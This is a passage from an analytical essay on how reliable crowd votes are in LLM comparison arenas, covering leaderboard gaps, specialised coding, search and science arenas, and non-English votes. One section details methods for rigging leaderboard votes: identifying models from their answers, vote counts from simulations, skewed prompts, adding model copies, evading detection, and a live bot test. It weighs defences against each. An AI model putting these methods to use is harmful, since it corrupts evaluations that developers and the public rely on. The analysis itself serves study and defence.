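Most gaps near the top are small. Moondra and colleagues report that on May 4, 2026, the top 50 models were within 50 points of each other. By the formula, even the first-placed model would beat the fiftieth only 57% of the time. (They give 53%, which doesn't match the Elo scale.)

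In scores without style control, a model that typically writes one standard deviation more gains 43 points, which could account for most of a 50-point lead. If the two models are versions of the same model, a 50-point lead probably means a direct win rate of 58% to 60% instead of 57%.

A company choosing between two models 10 points apart would need thousands of comparisons on its own prompts to confirm a difference that small, so price or speed is probably a better reason to pick one. If the gap is 100 points, a trial of 50 to 100 prompts is worth running because it could show whether the lead holds for the company's staff and their questions.

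## Can votes be rigged?

Chatbot Arena's anonymity protects a vote only if the voter can't tell which model wrote which answer. Someone who recognizes a favorite model can vote for it every time, however poor its answer, and each vote will look like an ordinary one.

Models are often recognizable by the typical length, layout and wording of their answers. Filtering out names doesn't hide these traits, and the platform couldn't remove them without changing the answers people came to compare.

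### How recognizable are the models?

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the platform's developers to measure this. They trained simple classifiers to tell one model's answers from those of 21 others. Classifiers that used only the number of words in an answer were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used which words appeared were right more than 95% of the time for most models, on the prompts that worked best.

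Newer models are recognizable too. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a detector on answers to prompts from arena data. Given two answers, one of which always came from the target model, it picked the right one 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a real arena, the target model is usually absent, and the detector would also have to detect that.

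When a model rarely appears, a detector's false alarms can send most of the rigged votes to the wrong models. The detector in Zhao and colleagues' study recognized 91% of the answers by Llama-2-7b-chat and correctly rejected 88.5% of the answers by other models. If Llama-2-7b-chat appeared in 30 of 1,000 battles, the detector would find it in about 27 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in about 210 of the other 970, because each battle has two answers that it could misidentify.

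Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, gave their classifier the harder task of identifying which of 25 models wrote each answer. They tested it on 360 answers from three models, collected from the live platform, and it identified the right model for 328 of them (91%).

### What rigged votes did in simulations

Zhao and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who votes in 10% of the battles in the 55k release and always picks the target model. The three models from their test of random voting climbed 4, 7 and 11 places. The same share of random votes had moved them less and in no consistent direction, whereas rigged votes all favor the target. When the developer voted in only 1% of battles, two models rose by two or three places and the third fell by two, so the effect was hard to tell from chance.

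Ten percent is a large share. Huang, Nasr and colleagues instead counted how many votes a particular move would take, using a log of 1.7 million real votes. They assumed that the attacker recognizes the target with 95% accuracy and doesn't vote in other battles. Some of their results were:

| Target model | Simulated move | Rigged votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
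| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column is so much larger because the site chooses the models for each battle. With 129 models drawn evenly, each appears in about one battle in 65.

Min and colleagues found that an attacker can also promote a model by voting in battles that don't include it. A Bradley-Terry score depends on how strong a model's opponents are, so every vote shifts other models' scores a little. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B can lower B's score enough for A to pass it. In a simulation where the attacker could always identify the models, the target model rose about 4 places on average over 20,000 battles when the attacker voted only in battles that included it, and about 10 when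 the attacker voted in all of them. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, voting in all of them still raised the target by 4 to 6 places.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested a simpler version of this strategy on the 100k release. The studies look more alike if we compare the number of battles the attacker enters with the size of the arena:

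| Study | Votes in the arena | Battles the attacker enters | Share | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 18,000 to 60,000 | 1% to 4% | A top-five model rises one place |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | 1% | The target rises about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Under 2% | Many models rise 2 or 3 places |
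| Cho and Kim | 140,000 | 2,000 | 1.4% | OpenAI's o3 rises from 5th to 2nd |

In simulation, a few percent of an arena's battles is therefore enough to move many models by at least one place. Moving a model to first place can take far more. In Cho and Kim's simulation, moving o3 from second place to first took another 20,000 battles.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the arena. This makes sense because doubling the honest votes halves the effect of each new one. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes, 1% would be about 92,000 votes. Smaller leaderboards are much easier to rig.

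These are rough estimates of what rigging would take on a site without defenses. Cho and Kim warn that their counts are useful for comparing strategies, but not for estimating what an attack on a live platform would require.

### Rigging with honest votes

An attacker may be able to rig the rankings with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues point out that someone could ask only the kind of question that a favorite model handles well and then vote sincerely. Each vote would be fair to the two answers, but the model would rank higher because its best subject came up too often.

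In one simulation, extra prompts in Hungarian raised the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and other models gained up to 15 places. These gains are probably too large. The researchers chose whichever language suited a model best, sometimes based on as few as 20 battles, and then added copies of those same battles. If a model had done well in them by luck, the copies repeated the lucky results, whereas new prompts in that language would have given more ordinary ones. However, broader categories such as mathematics and creative writing, which should be less prone to this problem, still allowed gains of up to 14 places.

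Someone who can submit models can also raise one model above another by adding copies of a third. Suppose A and B are tied, and C usually loses to A but often beats B. Adding ten copies of C would give A many easy wins and B many extra losses. Adding copies raised models by up to 15 places, though usually by one to seven. Ordinary voters can't do this, because the platform decides which models to list.

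Combining copies with skewed prompts produced the study's largest rise, 45 places, but only 9 of the 55 models gained more than ten places.

### The test on the live site

Researchers have mostly avoided testing vote rigging on the real leaderboard for ethical reasons, but Zhao and colleagues ran one small test there on October 13, 2024. Their program entered 100 prompts, collected the answers and voted "tie" each time to avoid favoring any model. It got past both of the site's bot checks.

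The test shows that the site accepted automated votes at the time, but it could have filtered them out before they reached the leaderboard. A hundred votes is also too few to test whether the site would detect a campaign of many thousands.

The test found some support for the 10% assumption. A fifth of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models released two days later. The site apparently shows new models much more often than others to collect votes quickly, so a developer could get a larger share of the votes on a new model than on an old one.

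### Defenses and what they cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the cost of rigging as

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

$N$ is the number of prompts or votes the attacker needs, and $m$ is the number one account can submit before the site stops it. The three costs are for an account, a single prompt or vote, and training the detector. Without defenses, one account is enough and each prompt or vote costs almost nothing, so the total is little more than the cost of the detector, about $440 in the experiment.

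The platform can raise the other two costs. If rigging takes 45,000 prompts and the site stops each account after 100, the attacker needs 450 accounts. Each defense also has a cost for honest visitors or for the ranking:

| Defense | Drawback | Chatbot Arena's position |
|---|---|---|
| Bot checks | Frequent checks annoy honest voters | In use in 2024 |
| Login | May change who votes and what they ask | The platform was adding it in early 2025 |
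| Vote limits | Can stop keen honest voters | Daily limits per internet address in 2024 |
| Detection of unusual voters | Can remove honest people with unusual tastes | In use in 2024 |
| Withholding vote data | Stops outsiders from checking the ranking | Promised in 2025 to publish all leaderboard votes |

It is unclear how strict some of these defenses are. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the company has since replaced, described login as optional. Arena's current offer of unlimited voting also seems inconsistent with a tight daily limit.

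Refusing repeated prompts would also make an attack more expensive, because Huang, Nasr and colleagues' detectors each worked on only one prompt. They estimated that preparing each new prompt would cost about $2.20, so 45,000 prompts would cost about $99,000. That estimate probably no longer holds, because Min and colleagues' classifier and Cho and Kim's detector also worked on prompts they hadn't seen in training. An attacker could therefore train a detector once and reuse it.

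The platform tests for unusual voters, but this kind of detection works best against careless attackers. In simulations, a similar test caught attackers who voted for the target model when it appeared and at random otherwise. It was much worse at catching those who followed the public ranking whenever the target was absent. When Min and colleagues' simulated attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, detection fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.

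Another approach is to discard surprising votes without identifying who cast them. Min and colleagues dropped every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning. The target still rose by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest filter they tried. This filter would also seriously distort a ranking based on honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter removes every win by the weaker model, including deserved ones.

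Huang, Nasr and colleagues also considered publishing slightly altered scores. An attacker who imitated the public ranking would copy the alterations and give themselves away. But everyone else would see a less accurate leaderboard, and larger alterations would make it even less accurate.

Withholding past votes might make rigging a little harder. In Min and colleagues' most realistic simulation, with 25 models, an attacker who had the past votes gained about five places on average, and one who had only the public scores gained fewer than three. In their larger simulation, the difference was about one place. I think publishing the votes is better, because outsiders can't look for rigging without them.

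Fleisig and colleagues say they know of no existing protection against skewed prompts or added copies. They suggest giving equal weight to groups of similar prompts. They also tested a scoring formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

### Who would want to rig votes, and has anyone?

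Developers have the most obvious motive to rig votes, because a high rank is good publicity. Constantin describes the leaderboard as used by every major lab, and Zhao and colleagues mention that Google's chief scientist pointed to an arena result when promoting a new model. Developers are also well placed to do it, because they can record their own models' answers and look for them in the arena.

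People have also bet on the rankings since at least 2024. Struct's *Will ChatGPT have the top AI model on December 31*, a page on a prediction-market tracking site, shows 505 traders and $243,000 in trades on a market decided by the arena leaderboard at the end of 2024. The sums have grown since. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* lists $1.81 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. Trading volume overstates what a rigger could win, since the same money can change hands many times.

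A bettor who rigs a leaderboard only needs the ranking to be wrong when the bet settles. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a Polymarket bet that will settle on the text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026. As a parallel, it cites a song that briefly topped Spotify's US chart in June 2026. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting site Kalshi had already paid out. Nobody has shown that a bettor bought the streams. Castle sells bot detection, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but a bettor could similarly profit from fake votes that are removed only after the bet settles.

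There is no confirmed case of anyone rigging the arena's ranking. In January 2025, the platform stated in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper that it wasn't aware of any attempts. An anonymous forum user later claimed to have rigged the ranking with a script and made money from bets, but the platform disputed this. The Llama 4 Maverick episode was a different problem, because the votes were genuine but Meta had tuned a model to please voters.

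The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that rigging is rare. A clumsy campaign would probably stand out, but one that spread rigged votes over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary votes could look like a small rise in a model's popularity.

### Wrong rankings and wrong labels

Rigging can move a ranking a long way while leaving most labels correct. Suppose two models are equally good and 100 of the 1,000 votes between them come from someone who always picks model X. X would get about 450 of the 900 honest votes and all 100 rigged ones, giving it 55% of the total and a 35-point Elo lead. But X had the better answer in about half of the rigged battles, so only about 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If those 100 votes had been cast at random, about 50 labels would still be wrong, but the two models would have stayed level.

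A campaign to rig votes for one model would do little harm on average to someone using the votes as labels. The 3,127 votes that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place in the simulation are less than 0.2% of the 1.7 million in the log. But they are about 6% of the votes on Claude, and their errors all favor it. A reward model trained mostly on battles involving Claude could learn to prefer Claude's style for no good reason.

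Voting on every battle does more harm to the labels. In Fleisig and colleagues' version, the attacker votes for the weaker model whenever the target is absent. Those labels will usually be wrong, and they affect models the attacker has no interest in. Skewed prompts can distort the ranking even when every label is honest. They can also spoil a dataset by filling it with one kind of question, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that a later test built from those prompts would favor similar models.

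A ranking is also easier to repair than a chatbot trained on the same votes. If the platform finds the rigged votes, it can delete them and recompute the scores. A developer who has already trained a chatbot on those votes would have to retrain it to be sure of removing their influence, and wouldn't know to do so unless the platform said which votes were fake.

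## Are votes in coding, search and science arenas more reliable?

Someone who asks Chatbot Arena about tax law may know little about tax and have no plans to use the answer. Votes in a specialized arena could be better because the voters know the field, need the answer for real work, or can see whether it works, for example by running the code. None of this guarantees a good label, since a skilled programmer can still pick the prettier of two web pages, and someone with a deadline may take whichever answer is quicker to use.

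### Code suggestions inside the editor

Copilot Arena collects votes from programmers while they work. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, describe an add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code that shows two suggested pieces of code, one above the other. Pressing Tab puts the top suggestion into the programmer's file, pressing Shift and Tab puts in the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. In three months the add-on collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten models. (A different Chi led the study of emotional support.)

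These voters have a reason to choose well, since they may have to fix a bad suggestion later. But an accepted suggestion isn't necessarily correct. A programmer might accept one with a small bug because fixing the bug is quicker than typing ten lines.

The votes are also a selective sample. The add-on served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and well under 1% of them led to a vote. Programmers can ignore both suggestions and keep typing, and the ranking leaves those cases out.

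Half of the votes came within seven seconds of the suggestions appearing. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that people considered both options instead of immediately accepting everything. Seven seconds is enough time to recognize code you were about to write yourself, but not to test it.

The longer the suggestions take to arrive, the less often programmers vote by accepting one. The add-on waits until both are ready before showing them, so the quicker model doesn't get a head start. It also shows fast pairs of models more often, which cut the typical wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. Slow pairs still get fewer votes each time they appear, and those votes may come from more patient people.

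The order of the suggestions could matter too, because programmers already press Tab to accept a single suggestion. Chi and colleagues randomize the order so that this habit doesn't favor any model in the ranking. But a vote from someone who pressed Tab without comparing the suggestions is still no better than a random label.

Copilot Arena ranks models differently from chat arenas. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.48 with the general one, and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three automatic coding tests. These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only ten models. The true correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

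Chi and colleagues attribute the differences to the tasks. Only 40% of the coding prompts in Chatbot Arena contain any code, and 2.6% are requests to fill a gap in existing code. In Copilot Arena, the models always receive some of the programmer's code, and most tasks involve filling a gap. For 31% of model pairs, the win rate on website and server code differed by at least 17 percentage points from the win rate on algorithm problems. Some of this may be chance, because algorithm problems make up 18% of the data, or about 46 votes per pair, which leaves a margin of error of around 14 points on each pair's win rate for those problems.

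A more realistic ranking isn't necessarily built on better labels. Chi and colleagues suggest that future work measure how long accepted code stays in the file. That would be a good test, because if a programmer deletes a suggestion an hour after accepting it, she made a poor choice by her own standards.

### Web pages and programs that run

WebDev Arena, from the Chatbot Arena team, runs the code written by two models and shows the visitor the resulting web apps side by side. When Willison tried it in December 2024, he asked for a tool written without React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Both models used React anyway, because the site's hidden instructions required it. The instructions also described the model as a great interface designer and called for a consistent color palette. A ranking based on such battles measures how well models build attractive React apps, a much narrower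 skill than programming.

Voters may also give more weight to how an app looks than to how well it works. Willison had asked for a tool that finds the headings in a web page, and the two apps looked almost identical, each with two boxes and a button. To find out which worked better, he would have had to paste in a page, press both buttons and compare the results. Voters who skip this can judge only by appearance. Researchers could measure how often this happens by adding battles in which the better-looking app has a broken button.

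At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led WebDev Arena by 196 points, which corresponds to a 76% win rate against the second-placed model. Gaps at the top of the chat leaderboard are usually far smaller. Voters may notice differences in quality more easily when they see the finished apps, but Claude may also have been much better at this kind of work.

*BigCodeArena* covers ten programming languages and lets visitors run both programs, click through them and edit the code before they vote. The paper argues that people often misjudge code they have only read. In its example, the code for two photo gallery programs looks equally sensible, but only one of them produces a working grid of pictures.

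The site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses, and its makers kept 4,731 votes after dropping every conversation in which the user hadn't run the code or had sent only one prompt. They had recruited 15 volunteer experts, who had to send at least two prompts per conversation. Since most visitors to chat arenas send only one, the filter probably kept a larger share of the volunteers' votes than of the public's. The votes' good agreement with an expert, mentioned earlier, may therefore be due to unusually careful voters.

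*BigCodeArena* also tested whether model judges predict the votes better when they see the results of running the code. Fifteen models judged the same battles with and without material such as screenshots and error messages, and 13 of them matched more votes with it. The median gain was about 5 percentage points. GPT-4o's agreement with the votes rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, with ties included.

This suggests that the votes depended partly on what happened when the code ran. It doesn't show that running the code made people's votes more accurate, since a judge that sees a screenshot may just start to share the voters' taste in design. But if taste in design explained the whole gain, the largest gains should be on web pages. The median gain there was only 3 points, compared with 6 on logic and algorithm problems and 14 on diagrams. The screenshots may have helped less with web pages because they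 show only the opening screen, while voters could click around.

### Data analysis

DSArena's users upload their own data and ask for an analysis, and two models each write a report. The reports average 13 pages and about 3,200 words, so reading two properly takes far longer than reading two chat answers. The user picks one of the models and the site picks the other, then hides which model wrote which report. Letting the user pick a model weakens the anonymity a little, because she knows it wrote one of the reports and may recognize its style.

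*DSArena* collected 2,038 votes on 12 models from 779 users. Users could give reasons for their votes, and did so for 1,751 of them. They called the winning report more complete in 61% of these, more accurate in 48%, better in its charts in 32% and faster in 11%. Users could tick "more accurate" without checking any of the numbers, so the 48% measures how often they believed the winning report was more accurate.

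Some measurable features of a report also predict whether it wins. If two reports are otherwise alike, the one with more figures (by one standard deviation) has a 63% chance of winning. The same difference in the number of tables or in the time taken to produce the report gives a 61% chance. Word count had no clear effect of its own. Extra tables and a longer running time may reflect a more thorough analysis, so these effects may not be entirely bias.

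Three model judges also chose between the reports in 500 of the battles. Each agreed with the users in 66% to 67% of these battles, and the judges' rankings of the 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at 0.46 to 0.64. The users picked the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time, which *DSArena* takes as a sign that people care more about visual presentation.

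That gap may not hold across all 2,038 votes, where the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time, almost the same as the judges' rate. The report with more pages won 68.9% of the sampled votes but 50.4% of all votes. These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the sample seems to have been unusual.

*DSArena* also looked at 37 battles in which the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15, while the judges chose it in 25 to 29. In one case, a user asked for a survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for something to happen, and preferred the report with stronger charts. All three judges preferred the other report, and two of them explained that it dealt properly with incomplete records and didn't treat the lack of a clear difference between two groups as proof that they were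 the same.

The user in that example probably missed something important. But the 37 battles are weak evidence about users in general, because the judges who tended to pick the more correct report had also decided which report was more correct. Fifteen out of 37 is also compatible with an even split.

### Answers with web sources

In March 2025, Chatbot Arena added a tab for models that search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes there in seven weeks for *Search Arena*. Anyone could vote without logging in. The answers came with clickable citations, so voters could check claims much more easily than in ordinary chat.

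Three experts judged a sample of 100 battles and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. If the two sides won about equally often, that would be a kappa of 0.36. Miroyan and colleagues used this check only to show that people weren't voting at random. It does show that, but the margin of error, about nine points, is too wide to conclude much more.

Answers with more citations won more often, even after adjusting for which models wrote them. One test of whether voters checked those citations used an AI model to compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim helped an answer about as much as citations to unrelated pages. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

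The natural explanation for these correlations is that voters count citations without opening them. But voters could instead be rewarding coverage, since an answer with many irrelevant citations may also make more claims and address more of the topic. A cleaner test would show different voters the same text with relevant citations, irrelevant citations or none.

Miroyan and colleagues ran one similar experiment. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat arena with and without web search, and turned off citations so that they couldn't sway voters. Voters had no clear preference overall, with 143 choosing the version with search, 156 the version without it, and 245 calling a tie. But on prompts asking for a specific fact, they preferred the version with search by more than chance would explain.

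This is encouraging, because search should help most on those prompts. The voters seem to have noticed a real difference without being told about it. But they may have noticed only that the answers with search contained more precise dates and numbers, whether or not these were right.

### Scientific literature

On SciArena, both models get the same 30 passages from published papers and write an answer with citations. The site tells them to use plain text and has another model remove any leftover formatting, so voters can't favor an answer for its bold headings.

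The early votes on SciArena came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site later opened to the public. The *SciArena* paper reports 20,832 votes but doesn't separate the researchers' votes from the public's, so we can't tell which group has more influence on the ranking.

A second expert from a closely related field judged 400 of the researchers' battles and agreed with their votes 82% of the time (kappa 0.76). When researchers judged their own battles again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time (kappa 0.91). These are among the highest agreement rates for any arena. They suggest that few of the researchers' votes were slips and that most of the disagreement came from differences between people.

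Three of the authors checked 150 public votes with the looser method described earlier, rating them clearly reasonable, arguable or wrong. They knew enough about the subject to judge 133, and rated 98 of those (73.7%) clearly reasonable.

We can roughly compare the two checks by assuming that an independent judge would match all the clearly reasonable votes, half of the 17.3% that were arguable and none of the 9.0% that were wrong. That gives 82% agreement, the same as between researchers. But the reviewers saw how people had voted, which may have made them more generous.

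SciArena's voters also seem to pay more attention to what a citation supports. The table shows how often an answer would beat an otherwise equal one if it had one standard deviation more of a given feature. The comparison assumes that both studies scaled the features the same way.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 58% | 54% |
| Number of citations | 55% | 51% |
| Citations that support the claim | 57% | 54% |
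| Citations that don't | 57% | 46% |

(The last row covers irrelevant citations for Search Arena, and irrelevant or contradicting ones for SciArena.)

Researchers may recognize the papers and know when a citation is out of place. The site's design could also explain some of the difference. Both models work from the same passages and follow the same format, so their answers probably vary less in length and number of citations. A gap of one standard deviation is then smaller in absolute terms, and we would expect it to change fewer votes even if the voters had the same habits.

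The best model judge tested on SciArena's votes, OpenAI's o3, matched only 65.1% of decisive votes. If two people agree 82% of the time, the formula given earlier implies that the best possible judge would match 82% to 90% of votes. So either the model judges were weak at this task, or the votes in the test were less consistent than those in the sample of 400.

### Research ideas that nobody has tried

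Ideation Arena's voters are at least as well qualified, but their task is harder. A panel of 105 active computer science researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons between AI-written research proposals. Each researcher judged topics that matched their expertise, without looking anything up.

*Ideation Arena* checked agreement on 3,888 battles that at least two researchers had judged. On overall quality, the researchers agreed 56.8% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. If every battle had a winner and each side won half the time, that agreement rate would give a kappa of only 0.14. The alpha is presumably much higher because it gives partial credit when one researcher calls a tie and another picks a winner.

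The agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the results for model judges. Gemini 3 Pro matched 72.6% of the experts' verdicts on overall quality. The formula for decisive votes implies that if two experts agree 56.8% of the time, no judge can match more than about 68% of their verdicts. The two percentages must therefore treat ties differently or describe different battles, so they don't show that Gemini predicts an expert's verdict better than another expert would.

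Despite the disagreement over single proposals, the ranking was stable. When the researchers recalculated it 200 times, each time with a random half of the panel, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Leaving out one field of computer science at a time changed the ranking even less. We would expect this stability when many noisy votes are cast on systems of very different quality, and the scores here ran from 675 to 1,294.

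The ranking may still reflect a shared bias toward longer proposals. Among systems with similar scores, the longer proposal won 53% to 59% of battles, depending on the aspect judged. Adjusting for length changed the order noticeably, and the adjusted rankings correlated with the originals at 0.75 to 0.88. As in chat arenas, though, some of the extra length may be useful detail.

The experts' scores for novelty, feasibility and the other aspects ranked the systems in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.95. The better systems may be better in every aspect, or the experts may have formed one overall impression and let it guide all five verdicts.

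### The checks side by side

| Arena | Who votes | What they compare | Check on the votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Programmers at work | Two code suggestions | Time taken to vote | Median of 7 seconds |
| BigCodeArena | The public and 15 volunteer experts | Code and what it does when run | One expert judged again | 80.4% agreement, kappa 0.61 |
| DSArena | People with their own data | Two full reports | Three model judges, 500 votes | 66% to 67% agreement |
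| Search Arena | The public | Two answers with web sources | Three experts, 100 battles, no ties | 68% agreement |
| SciArena, early votes | 102 trained researchers | Two answers citing papers | A second expert, 400 battles | 82% agreement, kappa 0.76 |
| SciArena, later votes | The public | Two answers citing papers | Three authors reviewed 133 votes | 73.7% clearly reasonable, 9.0% wrong |
| Ideation Arena | 105 researchers | Two research proposals | A second expert, 3,888 battles | 56.8% agreement, alpha 0.61 |

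The last column can't be used to rank the arenas because its figures weren't all measured the same way. DSArena's figure measures agreement with AI, and the figure for SciArena's public votes measures how often reviewers found a vote acceptable. Search Arena excluded ties, while Ideation Arena counted them as half. Only 11% of SciArena votes were ties or "both are bad", which makes high agreement easier to reach.

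These rates are also not clearly higher than the 73% to 83% from LMSYS's 2024 test of ordinary Chatbot Arena votes. But the lopsided pairs in that test inflated its rates, and *BigCodeArena* had a higher kappa.

### Is it expertise, stakes or seeing the result?

Voter expertise is the best-supported reason to expect more reliable votes in these arenas. SciArena's trained researchers agreed with each other and with their own earlier verdicts, and its voters seem to have penalized citations that didn't support the claim. Ideation Arena's researchers were just as expert but agreed much less, probably because nobody knows whether an untested idea will work, while a claim about published research can be checked against the papers. So expertise seems to help most when voters can check the answer against something.

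There is much less evidence on whether having a stake in the answer makes votes more reliable. Users of Copilot Arena and DSArena had real work to do, but neither project compared users' votes with independent human verdicts. Having a real task may make people less thorough, because they want to finish it. In DSArena, 81% of users who stopped an analysis after its rival had finished did so within ten minutes of running time.

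Seeing the output probably helps people judge code. In *BigCodeArena*, model judges predicted votes better when they could see the output, and the votes matched an expert's fairly well. But seeing the output doesn't help voters catch faults it hides, such as a finished-looking web page whose form loses what people type, or a clear chart made with the wrong statistical method.

These arenas differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences affect the reliability of votes. A better test would give the same pairs of programs to experienced programmers and beginners, and let half of each group run the code. If the researchers already knew which programs had bugs, they could measure how much experience helps, how much running the code helps, and whether beginners who run the code do as well as experienced programmers who only read it. To test the effect of stakes, they could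 also tell some participants that they would have to use the program they picked.

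## Are votes in languages other than English reliable?

A chatbot's answers in Polish or Basque can have faults that English speakers rarely see. They may read like translations, assume American customs or slip into English. Voters who know the language well can penalize these faults, but a ranking will show this only if enough of these voters take part.

### How few votes there are

In LMSYS's data from early 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese and every other language had less than 2%. The average model had about 8,000 votes. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is and we know their scores, the 95% margin of error on its own score after $n$ votes is roughly

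$$\frac{1.96 \times 400}{\ln 10 \times \sqrt{n/4}} \approx \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Elo points. Splitting the 8,000 votes by language gives:

| Share of votes | Votes per model | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | 8,000 | ±8 |
| English, 77% | 6,160 | ±9 |
| Chinese, 5% | 400 | ±34 |
| A language with 2% | 160 | ±54 |
| A language with 0.5% | 40 | ±108 |

In a language with 2% of the votes, two models would have to be about 76 points apart, with the higher-rated one winning 61% of the time, before the gap was statistically clear.

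The share of votes in other languages seems to have grown since then. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) drew 4,000 decisive votes from the 140k release of 2025. Of these, 54% were in English, 37% in another identified language, and 9% had no identified language. The sample covers only single-prompt battles between nine frequently shown models, so the shares for the whole platform may differ. Khalaf and colleagues list Polish, Russian and Chinese as the most common languages in the 140k release after English.

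The platform's growth has also made scores in less common languages more precise. Models on the November 2026 leaderboard average about 43,000 votes, so a language with 2% of the votes would have about 860 per model. The margin of error would then be 23 points, which is still wider than most gaps between the top models.

National arenas are much smaller. The team behind *EstLLM* (2026), a project to improve small models' Estonian, translated Chatbot Arena's interface and put it online. In nine months it collected about 15,000 votes on more than 50 models. Three of them show what small samples do to ranks:

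| Model | Score | 95% margin | Votes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,457 | −28/+41 | 964 | 1 |
| EstLLM 8B, merged with Llama's chat training | 1,384 | −47/+53 | 110 | 1 |
| EstLLM 8B, not merged | 1,376 | −40/+39 | 541 | 2 |

As on Chatbot Arena, the ranks allow for margins of error. DeepSeek's margin extends down to 1,429 and the merged EstLLM model's extends up to 1,437, so the merged model shares first place, even though the scores imply that DeepSeek would beat it 60% of the time. The other EstLLM version's margin reaches only 1,415. The two versions' scores are only 8 points apart, and the merged one ranks higher partly because it has so few votes, which widens its margin.

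### Do models really rank differently in each language?

Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to the votes in each language and language family in the 140k release. Depending on the language family, the top five models moved an average of 5 to 14 places from their overall ranks. xAI's Grok-4, third overall, came last of 52 models in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Each language's ranking also predicted the votes in that language much more confidently than the overall ranking did, and they conclude that votes within a language are far more consistent.

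Models probably vary in how well they handle different languages, but this analysis likely exaggerates the differences. It includes groups with as few as 50 votes, which is about two battles for each of the 52 models. A model that wins both has no upper limit on its Bradley-Terry score. Such a ranking will assign high probabilities to the votes it was fitted to, even if the results were luck. Random groups of votes gave less extreme scores, but that comparison is fair only if those groups were just as small. Grok-4 came out in July 2025, near the end of the period, so it may have had very few votes in Arabic or Hausa.

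Some small groups can't support a full ranking. On Italian creative-writing prompts, for example, one voter preferred a Llama 4 model to GPT-4.1 mini and another preferred o3 to an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, yet the fitted scores rank all four.

A better test would fit a ranking to half of the votes in a language and use it to predict the other half. If the language ranking predicted those votes better than the overall ranking did, the difference between the two rankings would be real.

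### What wins votes in French

The French government runs the largest of these national arenas, Compar:IA. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89% of its data is in French. *What Wins a Vote?* analyzes 137,293 decisive French votes and ranks 116 models. For each battle, the researchers reconstructed the text on the screen when the person voted, leaving out anything the models wrote later.

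They then added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as style control does. One was vocabulary variety, the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's length. The table converts their estimates into the win rate of an answer that has one standard deviation more of a feature than an otherwise equal rival:

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
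|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 55.9% | 54.3% | 52.6% |
| Headers | 55.0% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| List items | 53.9% | 51.6% | 50.4% |
| Emojis | 52.1% | 50.9% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | 51.2% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Length | – | – | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 53.9% |

Most of the formatting effects shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more headers, lists and bold text. The figure for length in the last column is probably too low, because that column also adjusts for a second vocabulary measure that falls automatically as a text gets longer, so some of the effect of length is attributed to that measure. Extra length mattered much more when answers were short. In the shorter half of battles, an answer one standard deviation longer won 59% of the time, compared with 52% in the longer half.

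These figures can't tell us whether French voters care less about length than Chatbot Arena's voters, because the two analyses scale length differently.

The estimates above compare answers after accounting for which model wrote them. Without that step, the effects look larger:

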